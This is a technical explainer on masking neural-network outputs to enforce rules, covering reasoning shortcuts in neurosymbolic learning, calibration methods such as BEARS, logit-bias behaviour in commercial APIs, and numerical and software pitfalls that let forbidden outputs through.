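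The experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into written sign-language symbols, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. The baseline was greedy masking, which always takes the most probable allowed token. Training improved the score in all nine combinations of model and task, by an average of 9.8 points out of 100. The largest gain was in translation with the smallest model, from 34.2 to 57.0. When trained with only one of the two training scores, whichever it was, the smallest model became worse at classifying abstracts than it had been before training.

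Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and returns the most probable one, needs no training and sometimes did better than the trained model. For finding names with the 8B model, it scored 85.7, compared with 78.7 for the trained model and 75.2 for greedy masking. Methods that approximate true conditioning had mixed results. With the 1B model and ten samples per input, importance sampling, one of these methods, was the best at classifying abstracts, scoring 44.2 against 40.0 for the trained model. In translation it scored 30.2, below greedy masking at 33.9. Correcting the distortion brings the output closer to the model's own probability distribution, which helps only if that distribution gives good outputs high probability.

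The trained model runs as fast as ordinary greedy masking but must be retrained for each new grammar, which is reasonable when thousands of requests share a format. When every request brings its own grammar, CARS is more practical because it needs no training and starts learning the dead ends from its first draw.

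## What if the rule depends on something the network must perceive?

The jaguar rule depends only on the country where the camera stands. If the camera's records give the country, the program always builds the right mask, barring clerical errors. But if old pictures have no location attached, a second network has to guess the country from the scenery, and a wrong guess can produce the wrong mask.

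### When the network misreads the condition

Write s for the true country, ŝ for the network's guess, and C(s) for the labels allowed in country s. The program masks with C(ŝ), so its answer always lies in C(ŝ). When the guess is right, C(ŝ) and C(s) are the same set and the answer obeys the true rule. The answer can therefore break the true rule only when the guess is wrong. If that happens for a share e of the pictures, then

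P(answer breaks the true rule) ≤ P(ŝ ≠ s) = e

This bound holds for any classifier, even if both networks tend to fail on the same pictures. For a rule with several conditions, the bound is the sum of the error rates on each condition.

If the scenery network misreads 30 of 1,000 Kenyan pictures, at most 30 masked answers can break the rule. Suppose it mistakes 20 of them for Brazil and 10 for Sri Lanka. The first 20 are all labeled jaguars, because the Brazilian mask allows nothing else. The other 10 are labeled leopards, which Kenya also has, so only 20 answers break the rule.

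A misread condition can also forbid the right answer. If the 20 "Brazilian" pictures show African cats, the mask removes the true label for all of them, and for any serval or caracal among the 10 "Sri Lankan" pictures, although those answers obey the Kenyan rule. The mask forbids the true label at the rule error rate r when the country is known, and at a rate of up to r + e when it has to be guessed.

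The program can limit the damage by averaging the masked predictions for each country, weighted by the network's confidence in that country. If the scenery network gives Kenya 0.9 and Brazil 0.1, the familiar picture gets 0.60 for leopard and 0.10 for jaguar. A wrong guess about the country then no longer makes the log loss infinite, as long as the true country keeps some probability. But the program can again answer "jaguar" in Kenya if it samples its answer from these averaged probabilities.

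The rate e is an average, and errors often cluster. Every frame from a Kenyan camera in dense forest might look Brazilian and get the wrong mask. Errors also add up when a system acts repeatedly. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantees of "shields", which check an agent's actions against a formal specification, depend on assumptions about perception. If a shield relies on a wrong perception once in 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such error in 100 decisions can be as high as 10 percent.

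Experiments often leave this error out. In the task with the "riding" rule, Sikka and colleagues gave the system the correct object labels, so e was zero. With 1 percent of the training data and unfamiliar combinations of objects, their rules raised the share of true relationships among the top 100 predictions from 59.4 to 70.1 percent. A system that had to recognise the rider and the horse itself would probably gain less.

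### Right answers from wrong concepts

Training the scenery network requires pictures labeled by country. An alternative is to train both networks together on species labels alone, in the hope that the rule will force the scenery network to learn the country. Researchers call an intermediate fact such as the country a concept.

The network may instead learn to report "Brazil" whenever the animal looks like a jaguar. Every answer would then agree with the rule for the reported country, but the mask would never correct a leopard that looks like a jaguar. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the network satisfies the rule and fits the training labels with concepts that don't mean what the designer intended.

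Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example with handwritten digits. A network reads pictures of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a program adds up the readings. The training data contain only two kinds of pair, a 0 with a 3 and a 1 with a 2, and the only label is the sum, which is always 3. Suppose the network confuses 1 and 2:

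| Pair of pictures | Intended reading | Swapped reading | Required sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |

Both readings satisfy every constraint and have zero loss. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that ordinary gradient training therefore cannot escape such a solution. The mistake shows only on new pairs, such as two pictures of a 1, for which the swapped network answers 4.

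There are eight ways to give the four digits different readings and still satisfy both constraints, and seven of them are shortcuts. If two digits may share a reading, there are 16.

A network can also satisfy a rule trivially. Marra and colleagues describe a network that sees three digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. It can read every picture as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains that a network can satisfy "P implies Q" by never predicting P. For example, a network trained to satisfy "leopard implies cat" might stop reporting leopards.

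A few labels can rule out wrong readings that satisfy the rule. Sikka and colleagues trained a digit reader on unlabelled triples in which the third digit was the last digit of the sum of the other two. If every pair of digits occurs, exactly ten readings satisfy all the triples. Each comes from multiplying the true digits by a fixed number from 0 to 9 and keeping the last digit. With a multiplier of 0, every digit is read as 0, and with a multiplier of 3, a 1 is read as 3 and a 2 as 6. Knowing how to read a 1 settles which of the ten is right. With two labelled pictures per digit, the triples raised accuracy from 53.3 to 97.7 percent, although the researchers also had to introduce the training data in stages to stop the network from collapsing to a degenerate solution.

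### Four causes and their remedies

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of reasoning shortcuts. Its main example is a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time. But an ambulance that reuses the same network and is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency might drive on towards a pedestrian.

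They define a shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. To count shortcuts, they assume that each picture determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the network's reading of them, and β the rule that computes the label. The network fits the data perfectly if

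β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts that always give the same reading for the same concepts is the number of functions α that satisfy this condition, minus one for the correct reading. It depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, the training loss, and the network's architecture, so a remedy could target any of these.

*Architecture.* Suppose the concepts are three bits and the label records whether their sum is odd. A network that reads all three together can replace each of the eight combinations with any of the four that have the same label, so 4⁸, or 65,536, solutions get every label right. If the same small network reads each bit separately, only the correct solution remains, because flipping all three bits changes the label. In the experiments, every network that read the bits together learned a shortcut, and none that read them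 separately did. In digit addition with every pair of digits present, separate reading reduced the share of networks that learned a shortcut to zero, from between 83 and 100 percent depending on the method.

A training loss can also require the network to reconstruct each picture from its concepts. This stops it from giving two digits the same reading, but swapping 1 and 2 loses no information, so all eight solutions to the small addition problem remain possible.

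A second task that uses the same concepts adds constraints. In the small problem, learning products as well as sums reduces the eight solutions to four, because it separates the pair 0 and 3 from the pair 1 and 2. Products don't determine the order within a pair, since multiplication ignores order, as addition does. Learning to subtract the second digit from the first would leave only the correct solution. In a test on other pairs, networks trained on sums alone had a concept F1 score of 0 out of 100, while those trained on both scored between 98.3 and 99.8.

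*Data.* Labels for the concepts themselves are the most direct remedy, and the most expensive.

Even a network that reads each digit separately can fail when some combinations of digits are missing from the data. One test used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The table shows the concept F1 scores for three ways of combining a network with logic: DeepProbLog, which computes the probability of each sum exactly; the semantic loss; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth. The entropy term rewards the network for using all the digits equally often.

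| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the scores for the sums were between 85.1 and 99.3, so an engineer who checked only the final answers would have noticed little wrong.

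The problem also appears in real driving scenes, where DeepProbLog had to identify 21 concepts and choose among four actions. Its actions always obeyed the safety rules and had an F1 score of 71.4, but its concepts scored only 39.4. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A network trained on the concept labels alone had a concept score of 60.3, so 60 may be close to the limit for this network and these labels, some of which were poor.

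A newer option is to use a pretrained vision-language model to label the concepts. Marra and colleagues note that this saves manual labelling but may introduce that model's errors.

### Shortcuts as symmetries

Takemura and colleagues ask whether one can find shortcuts from the constraints alone, before training. They mostly consider one-to-one readings, where each concept has its own label. Their main observation is that shortcuts come from symmetries. In the addition problem, swapping 1 and 2 leaves every constraint true, just as a rectangle looks the same after a half turn.

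A quick test for shortcuts is to swap each pair of concepts in turn and see whether the constraints still hold. If they hold for any swap, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that a problem without shortcuts always passes the test, but a problem that passes can still have shortcuts. Suppose the digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each reading is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Every swap breaks the rule, but reading 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 2 and 0, or as 2, 0 and 1, satisfies it.

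A complete check must search all possible readings. Takemura and colleagues use a logic solver that either proves the intended reading is the only one or lists the others. Deciding whether a problem is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, the same class of difficulty as computing Z for a joint rule.

To remove shortcuts, their program picks one, finds a concept that is misread under that shortcut, and labels the concept with its correct reading. It repeats this until only the intended reading is left. In the addition problem, labeling 1 also determines 2 and leaves two solutions. Labeling 0 then removes the last shortcut. They prove that any strategy needs at least log_r(k + 1) labels when there are k shortcuts and r possible readings. With seven shortcuts and four readings, that is 1.5, so at least two labels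 are needed. The three-digit problem needs only one.

They ran the check and the repair on eight benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Readings fixed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums (MNIST-Half) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Digit sums (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Coloured shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
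| Driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

The search took at most about half a second because it stopped after 10,000 solutions. For the shapes and the first driving benchmark, the repair had to fix every output, which amounts to labelling all the concepts. But for the benchmarks without digits, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples each, and the full training data might rule out many of these shortcuts.

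The check works only if the designer can write down the constraints. It shows that a network could learn a shortcut, not that a particular network has learned one.

### Confident about the wrong concepts

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) found that networks usually don't assign low confidence to concepts learned through a shortcut. Low confidence would at least warn users when a shortcut is unavoidable. On digit sums with some pairs missing, DeepProbLog got over 90 percent of the sums right but only about 43 percent of the digits. Its expected calibration error was 0.02 for the sums and 0.69 for the digits, so good calibration on the sums didn't reveal that the digits were wrong.

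Their method, BEARS, trains several concept readers one after another and averages their predictions. Each new reader learns to maximise

fit to the labels + γ₁ · KL(its concepts ‖ the ensemble's average) + γ₂ · entropy of its concepts

The first term keeps the final answers accurate, the second rewards a reader for predicting different concepts from the rest of the ensemble, and the third rewards it for being uncertain. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the terms. If one reader classifies a picture as a 1 and another classifies it as a 2, averaging their predictions gives each digit a probability of one half. If the data allow only one interpretation, all the readers must agree, so the average stays confident.

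For DeepProbLog, the calibration errors were:

| Test | Alone | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Sums | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Digits, in pairs absent from training | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Sums, for pairs absent from training | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Driving, all concepts together | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

An ordinary ensemble helps much less, because nothing pushes its members towards different shortcuts. BEARS still leaves a large error, makes the sums slightly less well calibrated on familiar pairs, and doesn't correct any concepts. Training time grows in proportion to the number of readers, which is usually five to ten.

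The uncertainty is useful for deciding what to label. On a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues repeatedly requested labels where the network's concept predictions were least certain. Concept accuracy passed 90 percent after 50 labels with BEARS, but levelled off at around 75 percent without it, where choosing by uncertainty did no better than choosing at random. The ecologist could also use the uncertainty to apply the country mask only when the readers predict the same country.

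### Doubt that independent outputs can't express

BEARS needs several readers partly because of a limit on what a single one can express. Many systems treat concepts as independent given the picture, so they can't represent correlations, as with the zebras and wildebeest. Suppose the network can't tell which of two pictures is the 1 and which is the 2, but knows that they add up to 3. It should give "1, 2" and "2, 1" a probability of one half each. Each picture then has an even chance of being a 1 or a 2, and independent outputs with those chances give:

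| Reading | Sum | Appropriate doubt | Independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |

The independent network now gets the sum right only half the time. To get it right every time, it has to commit to one of the two readings, and nothing in the data shows which is correct.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, make this argument for pairs of pictures showing 0 or 1, where the label is whether the digits differ. Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout never changes the label. All 20 of their independent networks learned to predict the label, and 11 of them had the digits swapped.

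They also prove a general result for yes-or-no concepts. If an independent network is unsure about two concepts, all four combinations of their values have positive probability, so all four must give the correct label. In general, the network can spread its probability over a set of readings without getting labels wrong only if the set fixes some concepts and leaves the others completely free. It can express every possible degree of doubt only if each input has at most two readings and they differ in a single concept. The condition holds when a concept doesn't affect the label, but a designer would rarely include such a concept in a rule.

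Other researchers doubt that independence does much harm. Van Krieken and colleagues had argued that it biases training towards picking one solution arbitrarily. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that this earlier work trained only on examples that satisfied the rule. They tested a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on, using a picture of a 1 for "on" and a 0 for "off". They included examples that broke the rule and saw no such bias with independent outputs.

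The bias did appear in a network with one softmax over all four combinations. The gradient of −ln Z causes it by raising the allowed logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The allowed combination that starts with the highest probability therefore gains the most at each step and eventually has nearly all the probability.

van Krieken and colleagues answer that the traffic light has no shortcut. Only two lit lamps break the rule, so those examples teach the network what a 1 looks like, and it can work out the 0 from the rest. They compared several designs on both tasks. The sequential network predicts the second digit after the first, and the "even" loss trains a network to give equal probability to every reading that fits the label. All of the designs below got at least 99.7 percent of the labels right.

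| Network and loss | Traffic light: concept accuracy | Traffic light: calibration error | Same or different: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.550 |
| One softmax, semantic loss | 69.3% | 0.297 | 0.450 |
| One softmax, even loss | 75.7% | 0.008 | 0.066 |
| Sequential, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.550 |
| Sequential, even loss | 88.8% | 0.150 | 0.102 |

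The two sides mostly address different questions. A network with independent outputs can learn the right concepts when the data determine them, as Faronius and Dos Martires found, but it can't represent the appropriate uncertainty when the data don't. Dropping independence isn't enough, since the sequential network with the semantic loss was just as overconfident on the second task. The even loss fixed most of that, but on the traffic light it left networks uncertain about digits they could have learned, so no design did well on both tasks.

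Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice and list several systems that don't assume it. BEARS also avoids it, because averaging the outputs of readers that each assume independence generally gives a distribution without it. Semantic probabilistic layers use the same kind of average inside a single network.

### When the mask itself is unknown

Sometimes a rule is exact, but computing the mask in advance would take too long. In civil engineering, each action might be a change to a building's design, and checking whether it is permissible may take a long simulation. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) study an agent that has to discover the mask by trying actions.

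They assume that every action in every state has d known features, and that a weighted sum of these, the validity score, is positive exactly when the action is valid. The agent doesn't know the weights, but each time it tries an action, it learns that action's exact score. An invalid action ends the episode, and the agent gets no more reward until the next episode.

Suppose there are two features, and the agent knows that the squares of the two weights add to at most 1. It tries an action with features (1, 0) and sees a score of 0.5, so the first weight is 0.5 and the second lies between −0.87 and 0.87. An action with features (2, 1) must then score between 0.13 and 1.87, so the agent can certify it as valid without trying it. An action with features (−2, 1) is certainly invalid. An action with features (1, 1) could score between −0.37 and 1.37, so it remains uncertified.

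An agent that avoids actions it knows to be invalid makes at most d mistakes, however many states and actions the problem has. If an action's features are a weighted sum of the features of actions the agent has already tried, the agent can calculate that action's score. It can therefore only make a mistake on an action whose features are not such a sum, and it can try at most d of those.

The agent must still choose where to make its mistakes. An optimistic agent assumes the most favourable mask that fits its observations. Reboul and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. But this optimism can be wasteful on easier problems. For example, an agent might face a row of doors, one of which leads to a reward of 10. Many others are invalid and end the episode with nothing. A few open onto a corridor worth 8, at the end of which the agent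 can test the same doors again for one more point. Even after finding the corridor, the optimistic agent never uses it, because any untested door might be worth 10. A planning agent collects the 8 points first and runs its tests at the end, where a failure loses little.

In 1,000 small random problems, the two methods did about equally well when they started with no knowledge of the mask. When they started from an earlier mask that was close to the new one, both did much better, and the planning agent usually outperformed the other method because it had more certified actions to use on the way to its tests.

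Restricting the agent to certified actions guarantees that it never breaks the rule, which the validity predictions of Zabounidis and colleagues can't do. But an agent that starts with no certified actions has to take risks to learn anything. Where a single invalid action could injure someone, it needs a simulator or a set of actions already known to be safe. The certificates also require exact scores and features, so a certified action may be invalid if a network has to estimate the features from a camera picture.

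## What exactly is guaranteed, and what breaks it in practice?

For every input x, the masked model gives a probability of exactly zero to every output outside C(x), the set of allowed outputs. This holds under three conditions:

- The program computes the mask correctly.
- The mask allows at least one output.
- Nothing later in the program changes the answer.

The proof holds for any network, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero whatever the network computed. Someone who tampers with the pixels of a picture from Kenya may get the masked model to call a leopard a serval, but can't get it to answer "jaguar". TorchLean's *BugZoo* contains a version of this proof for attention, verified by the proof checker Lean. Attention is the step in which a language model weighs the other tokens in a text, and the mask hides the tokens that come later. The theorem holds for true minus infinity,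 but not for a large negative number used in its place.

An output that is guaranteed to follow the rule can still be wrong, and the network may not have learned the rule. The guarantee holds only if the program has correct information about whatever the rule depends on, such as the country. When a rule covers several labels together, the program must choose a whole allowed combination instead of thresholding each label separately.

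### How much a finite penalty lets through

Subtracting 10 from a forbidden logit multiplies the output's odds by exp(−10), or about 4.5 in 100,000, but the output can still be the most likely one if its logit was high enough. For example, if the forbidden logit was 12 above the highest allowed logit, it is still 2 above after the subtraction, so the forbidden output is e², or about 7, times as likely as the best allowed one. A program that takes the top label then breaks the rule every time it sees that input.

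If the program draws its answers at random, the expected number of forbidden answers in a million calls is:

| Penalty | Forbidden probability 0.01 before the penalty | Kenyan picture (0.644) | Forbidden logit ahead by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 644,000 | 999,994 |
| 5 | 68 | 12,000 | 999,000 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 82 | 881,000 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 335 |
| 30 | less than 0.000001 | less than 0.000001 | 0.015 |
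| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A few unusual inputs can account for nearly all the violations. Suppose that 999,000 of the million calls are like those in the first column and 1,000 are like those in the last. With a penalty of 10, the program gives about 881 forbidden answers on average, and less than one of them comes from the 999,000 ordinary calls. Tests on ordinary inputs would miss the problem, and a user who wants the forbidden answer can search for the unusual inputs.

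To keep the expected number of violations below one in a million calls, the penalty must exceed the forbidden logit's lead by about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. Generated text needs a larger margin because each token is a separate draw. If every text has 500 tokens and each step matches the case in the first column, a penalty of 10 lets through about 230 forbidden tokens in a million texts.

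### Hard and soft masks in CALM

A finite penalty is reasonable when an occasional violation does little harm. Some language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and often keep checking after they have found the answer. *CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens this reasoning with a mask. After each reasoning step, its program has the model generate a trial answer, without adding it to the text. Once four steps in a row give the same answer, but no earlier than the tenth step, the program masks "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which often begin another round of checking.

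The hard version adds minus infinity to their logits. The soft version adds

−10 · (1 − ρᶜ)

where c is the number of times these words have appeared since the trial answers agreed, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first occurrence is free. With ρ = 0.98, the best of six values tried, the penalty is 0.2 after one occurrence, 1.8 after ten and 8.7 after a hundred, and it never quite reaches 10.

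The table shows average accuracy and length over five sets of mathematics and science questions. The models are versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Model | No mask | Soft mask | Hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 64.6%, 8,254 tokens | 66.5%, 6,518 tokens | 65.7%, 6,192 tokens |
| Qwen 14B | 70.6%, 7,075 tokens | 72.8%, 6,062 tokens | 72.1%, 5,758 tokens |
| Qwen 32B | 73.2%, 6,968 tokens | 72.9%, 5,745 tokens | 73.2%, 5,465 tokens |
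| Llama 8B | 50.0%, 7,915 tokens | 49.9%, 6,460 tokens | 50.2%, 6,243 tokens |

The hard mask saved more tokens than the soft mask with every model, but neither was consistently more accurate. Both did much better than stopping the reasoning as soon as consecutive trial answers agree, which lowered accuracy by 17 to 36 points. A soft mask is good enough here because a stray "Wait" wastes only a few tokens, but it would be a poor way to stop a program from issuing a dangerous command.

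Even the hard version bans only particular spellings of a word. Liu and colleagues list 60 strings, including three capitalisations each of "Wait" and "Alternatively", and "H" or "h" followed by one to twelve m's, all with and without a space in front. When the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) splits a string into several tokens, the mask blocks the last one only if the text already ends with the others. This covers one split per string, so a model could still write "Wait" as "W" and "ait". It could also write "Hold on", which isn't on the list.

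Masking more words didn't help. On one set of questions, Qwen 7B scored 92.3 percent with the three words masked and 90.1 percent with eight, including "But", "So" and "Therefore". Its answers also grew from 2,843 to 3,316 tokens.

### What companies promise about token biases

Users of a commercial model usually can't change its logits directly, but some services let them add a bias to chosen tokens. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* allows values from −100 to 100 and says that −100 "should result in a ban". An older help page, *Using logit bias to define token probability*, said only that −100 would block a token "in most cases". OpenAI's current help page says that −100 "strongly discourages" the token, and that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens.

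A logit bias of −100 effectively bans a single token. It multiplies the token's odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so even one violation in a million draws would require the token's original logit to exceed the others by more than 86. The main gap is that the same word can be written with different tokens. OpenAI's example discourages "time" with and without a leading space but leaves "Time" untouched. If a word consists of several tokens, a bias on one of them also affects every other word that contains that token.

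The bias may also be unavailable. OpenAI warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter, and in 2025 Microsoft listed token biases among the features its reasoning models did not support. Users should check that an unsupported bias produces an error, because a service that silently ignored it would return unmasked answers.

### Large constants in low precision

A program can mask a logit with a constant such as −100,000,000 instead of minus infinity. The resulting probability, which Huang and Ontañón call "virtually zero", is exactly zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as long as some allowed logit has a normal size. This is because exponentials smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵ round to zero, which happens once a logit is about 104 below the largest.

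Networks often run in 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory. The largest number in the common float16 format is 65,504, so −100,000,000 doesn't fit. Depending on the software, it becomes minus infinity or causes an error. Using −65,504 instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because adding two such masks gives minus infinity again. A programmer may therefore have a hard mask without knowing it, though this makes no difference until a mask forbids every output.

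### When every output is forbidden

If someone enters a country code that isn't in the database and the program gets an empty list of allowed cats, it sets the logits for all four labels to minus infinity, and the softmax is undefined. *Safe Softmax*, a page in the documentation for the neural network library PyTorch, shows an example in which the softmax of a fully masked column returns NaN ("not a number") in every position. This happens because the usual code first subtracts the largest logit from every logit, and minus infinity minus minus infinity is undefined.

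If the mask sets all four logits to −100,000,000, the softmax gives each label a probability of 0.25. Adding −100,000,000 to the logits instead of replacing them has the same effect, because 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart and the original logits of 2, 1, 0 and 3 are lost to rounding. The program then outputs "jaguar" in a quarter of its draws and reports no error.

NaN is usually easier to notice, but software that looks for the largest of four NaNs may return the first label. PyTorch's *Add a private _safe_softmax (#131060)* records that several users complained about fully masked rows in attention before the developers changed how the library treats them. The developers considered giving every item equal weight, which in a classifier would give forbidden labels positive probability. It is better to count the allowed outputs before the softmax and return "no allowed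 answer" if there are none.

In training, one fully masked row can spoil the whole update. In *Masked Query Gradient Flow to Keys and Values*, a PyTorch forum discussion, a user left the masked row out of the loss, so its gradient should have been zero. But the software multiplied that zero by NaN, which gives NaN, and the NaN spread to inputs that the row shared with other rows.

### Zero times infinity in the loss

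A loss function can fail even if the mask allows several outputs. Some programs compute the cross-entropy as a sum over all labels,

−Σ t(y) ln p(y)

where t(y) is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. For the masked jaguar, this multiplies 0 by minus infinity. Mathematicians define the product as zero here, but a computer returns NaN, and so the whole sum is NaN. Code that looks up only the true label's probability avoids this. The entropy bonus in reinforcement learning contains the product p ln p and has the same problem, which a programmer can avoid by summing over the allowed actions only.

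Label smoothing causes a different failure. It moves part of the target from the true label to all labels equally, and PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* offers it as an option that is off by default. With a smoothing setting of 0.1 and four labels, the masked label, jaguar, gets a target of 0.025. The loss is then infinite if the mask sets jaguar's logit to −∞, and about 2.5 million if it uses −100,000,000 instead. Spreading the 0.1 over only the three allowed cats fixes this.

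### Drawing an output with zero probability

If a program samples its output, the guarantee also depends on the sampler. The documentation for PyTorch's sampler, *torch.multinomial*, requires weights to be finite, non-negative and not all zero, which rules out a row where every output is masked. But the sampler has returned forbidden outputs even when the weights were valid.

In *Bad behavior of `.multinomial()` function?*, a user of PyTorch 0.3, an early version, reported drawing masked items at a rate of 0.00043 over 100,000 runs. That would be about 430 violations per million calls, more than a penalty of 10 allows for the Kenyan picture. Another user couldn't reproduce the fault at first. *Multinomial raise error (#12490)* describes a different problem in PyTorch. When a program requested three different items but only one had a positive probability, the sampler filled the remaining places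 with the first item on the list, even if its probability was zero. It now raises an error.

A sampler typically adds up the probabilities in order and finds where a random number falls among the running totals. A forbidden output adds nothing to the total, so no random number should land on it. But graphics processors add up different parts of the list in parallel, and rounding can make the running total drop slightly when it should rise or stay the same. PyTorch's *Fix multinomial CUDA misalignment and non-deterministic behavior (#55364)* replaced 16-bit totals with 32-bit ones. This fixed the reported faults, but the developers noted that totals could still occasionally drop.

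In *Torch.multinomial with generator is not determinstic under certain conditions*, a user with more than 10,000 categories reported that repeated runs sometimes gave results one position apart. In a language model's vocabulary, the token next to an allowed one may well be forbidden. A program can guard against this with little computation by checking each drawn output against the mask and drawing again if it is forbidden.

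### Text cut off by a length limit

Constrained decoding ensures that unfinished text can still become valid, but a length limit may stop generation first. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide promises responses that always follow the user's schema, a description of the fields and values in a data file. It lists two exceptions: the model may refuse a request for safety reasons, or the response may reach the token limit before it is complete.

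The second exception is more likely with models that reason first, because the reasoning counts towards the limit. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user of GPT-5 mini describes a request with a strict schema and a limit of 8,000 tokens. The model used most of the tokens on reasoning and web searches, and the responses were consistently incomplete. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens at first. It says a response cut off this way has the status "incomplete", with the token limit given as the reason.

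Programs should check this status even if the text looks valid. For example, if the format is a single whole number, a herd count of 120 that is cut off after two digits becomes 12, which the grammar accepts.

### Errors in the surrounding code

The mask is often a few lines of code outside the network, so an engineer who exports only the network to a camera's built-in computer omits the mask, and the Kenyan picture gets the label "jaguar" again. A quick trial may miss this. If the base model answers "jaguar" for 8 percent of pictures, there is about a 43 percent chance that ten random pictures will include none of them. An unrelated setting can also switch a mask off. TorchLean cites a report that one of PyTorch's attention functions ignored its mask when the user also asked to see the attention weights.

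A mask can be present but wrong. TorchLean also shows an attention mask with true and false swapped, which hides the earlier tokens and reveals the later ones. In the camera software, retraining the network might change the label order from leopard, serval, caracal, jaguar to alphabetical. The old mask, which forbids the fourth label, would then forbid servals and allow jaguars. The program would report no error because the list still has four entries. Storing the mask by label name avoids this mistake.

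Later calculations can bring a forbidden output back. If the software averages the probabilities of five copies of the network and one copy has no mask, jaguar gets a fifth of 0.644, or 0.129, which means about 129,000 forbidden answers in a million draws. Averaging the logits would keep jaguar out, since any average that includes minus infinity is minus infinity. Some programs also raise every probability to at least some minimum, such as 0.0000001, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With 2,000 forbidden species, this adds up to about 200 violations in a million draws. The mask should therefore be applied after any averaging or smoothing.

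The program keeps enforcing a rule after the rule goes out of date. Suppose the software for a wildlife camera masks out the label "jaguar" because no jaguars live in the area. If a nearby reserve then brings in jaguars, the software will label every one of them as another cat, and all the tests of the mask will still pass.

### Testing each condition

Random testing is a slow way to confirm that violations are rare. If one call in a million breaks the rule, a tester needs about three million random calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing a violation. Tests aimed at each condition need far fewer calls.

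The guarantee depends on the mask being correct. One way to test this is to list the allowed outputs by hand for a few dozen inputs, including odd ones, and compare them by name with what the program allows. For a text format, the test can feed in known valid and invalid texts one token at a time. The mask should accept every token of the valid texts and block each invalid text at some point, which may be its end. These tests should be repeated whenever the labels, the tokenizer or the library changes. BStudent (2023), in *note on torch 1.11 vs torch 2.1 compatibility*, reported a function that worked in one version of PyTorch and returned NaN losses in a later one.

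*At least one output is allowed.* One test runs the rule on every country code, a blank code and a misspelled one, and counts the allowed labels each time. A second test gives the program an empty list of allowed labels and checks that it stops or passes the picture to a person.

The guarantee holds only if nothing after the mask changes the answer. To test this, developers can run the finished software on the device that will use it, replace the network's logits with 1,000 for a forbidden label and 0 for the rest, and request 1,000 answers. None should be forbidden. If the mask is missing, or if the software only applies a penalty of 100, the first answer will be forbidden. The test should cover several forbidden labels and use the same settings that users will have. If a company's service hides the logits, developers can instead ask the model directly for the banned word in several spellings.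 For generated text, they can also set a very low token limit and check that the program rejects the unfinished result.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the rule is still true, but that needs a test as well. The rule should have a review date, and the system should record how often the base model's top label is forbidden. If the share of pictures that the base model labels "jaguar" rises from 8 to 15 percent at one camera, someone should look at those pictures.

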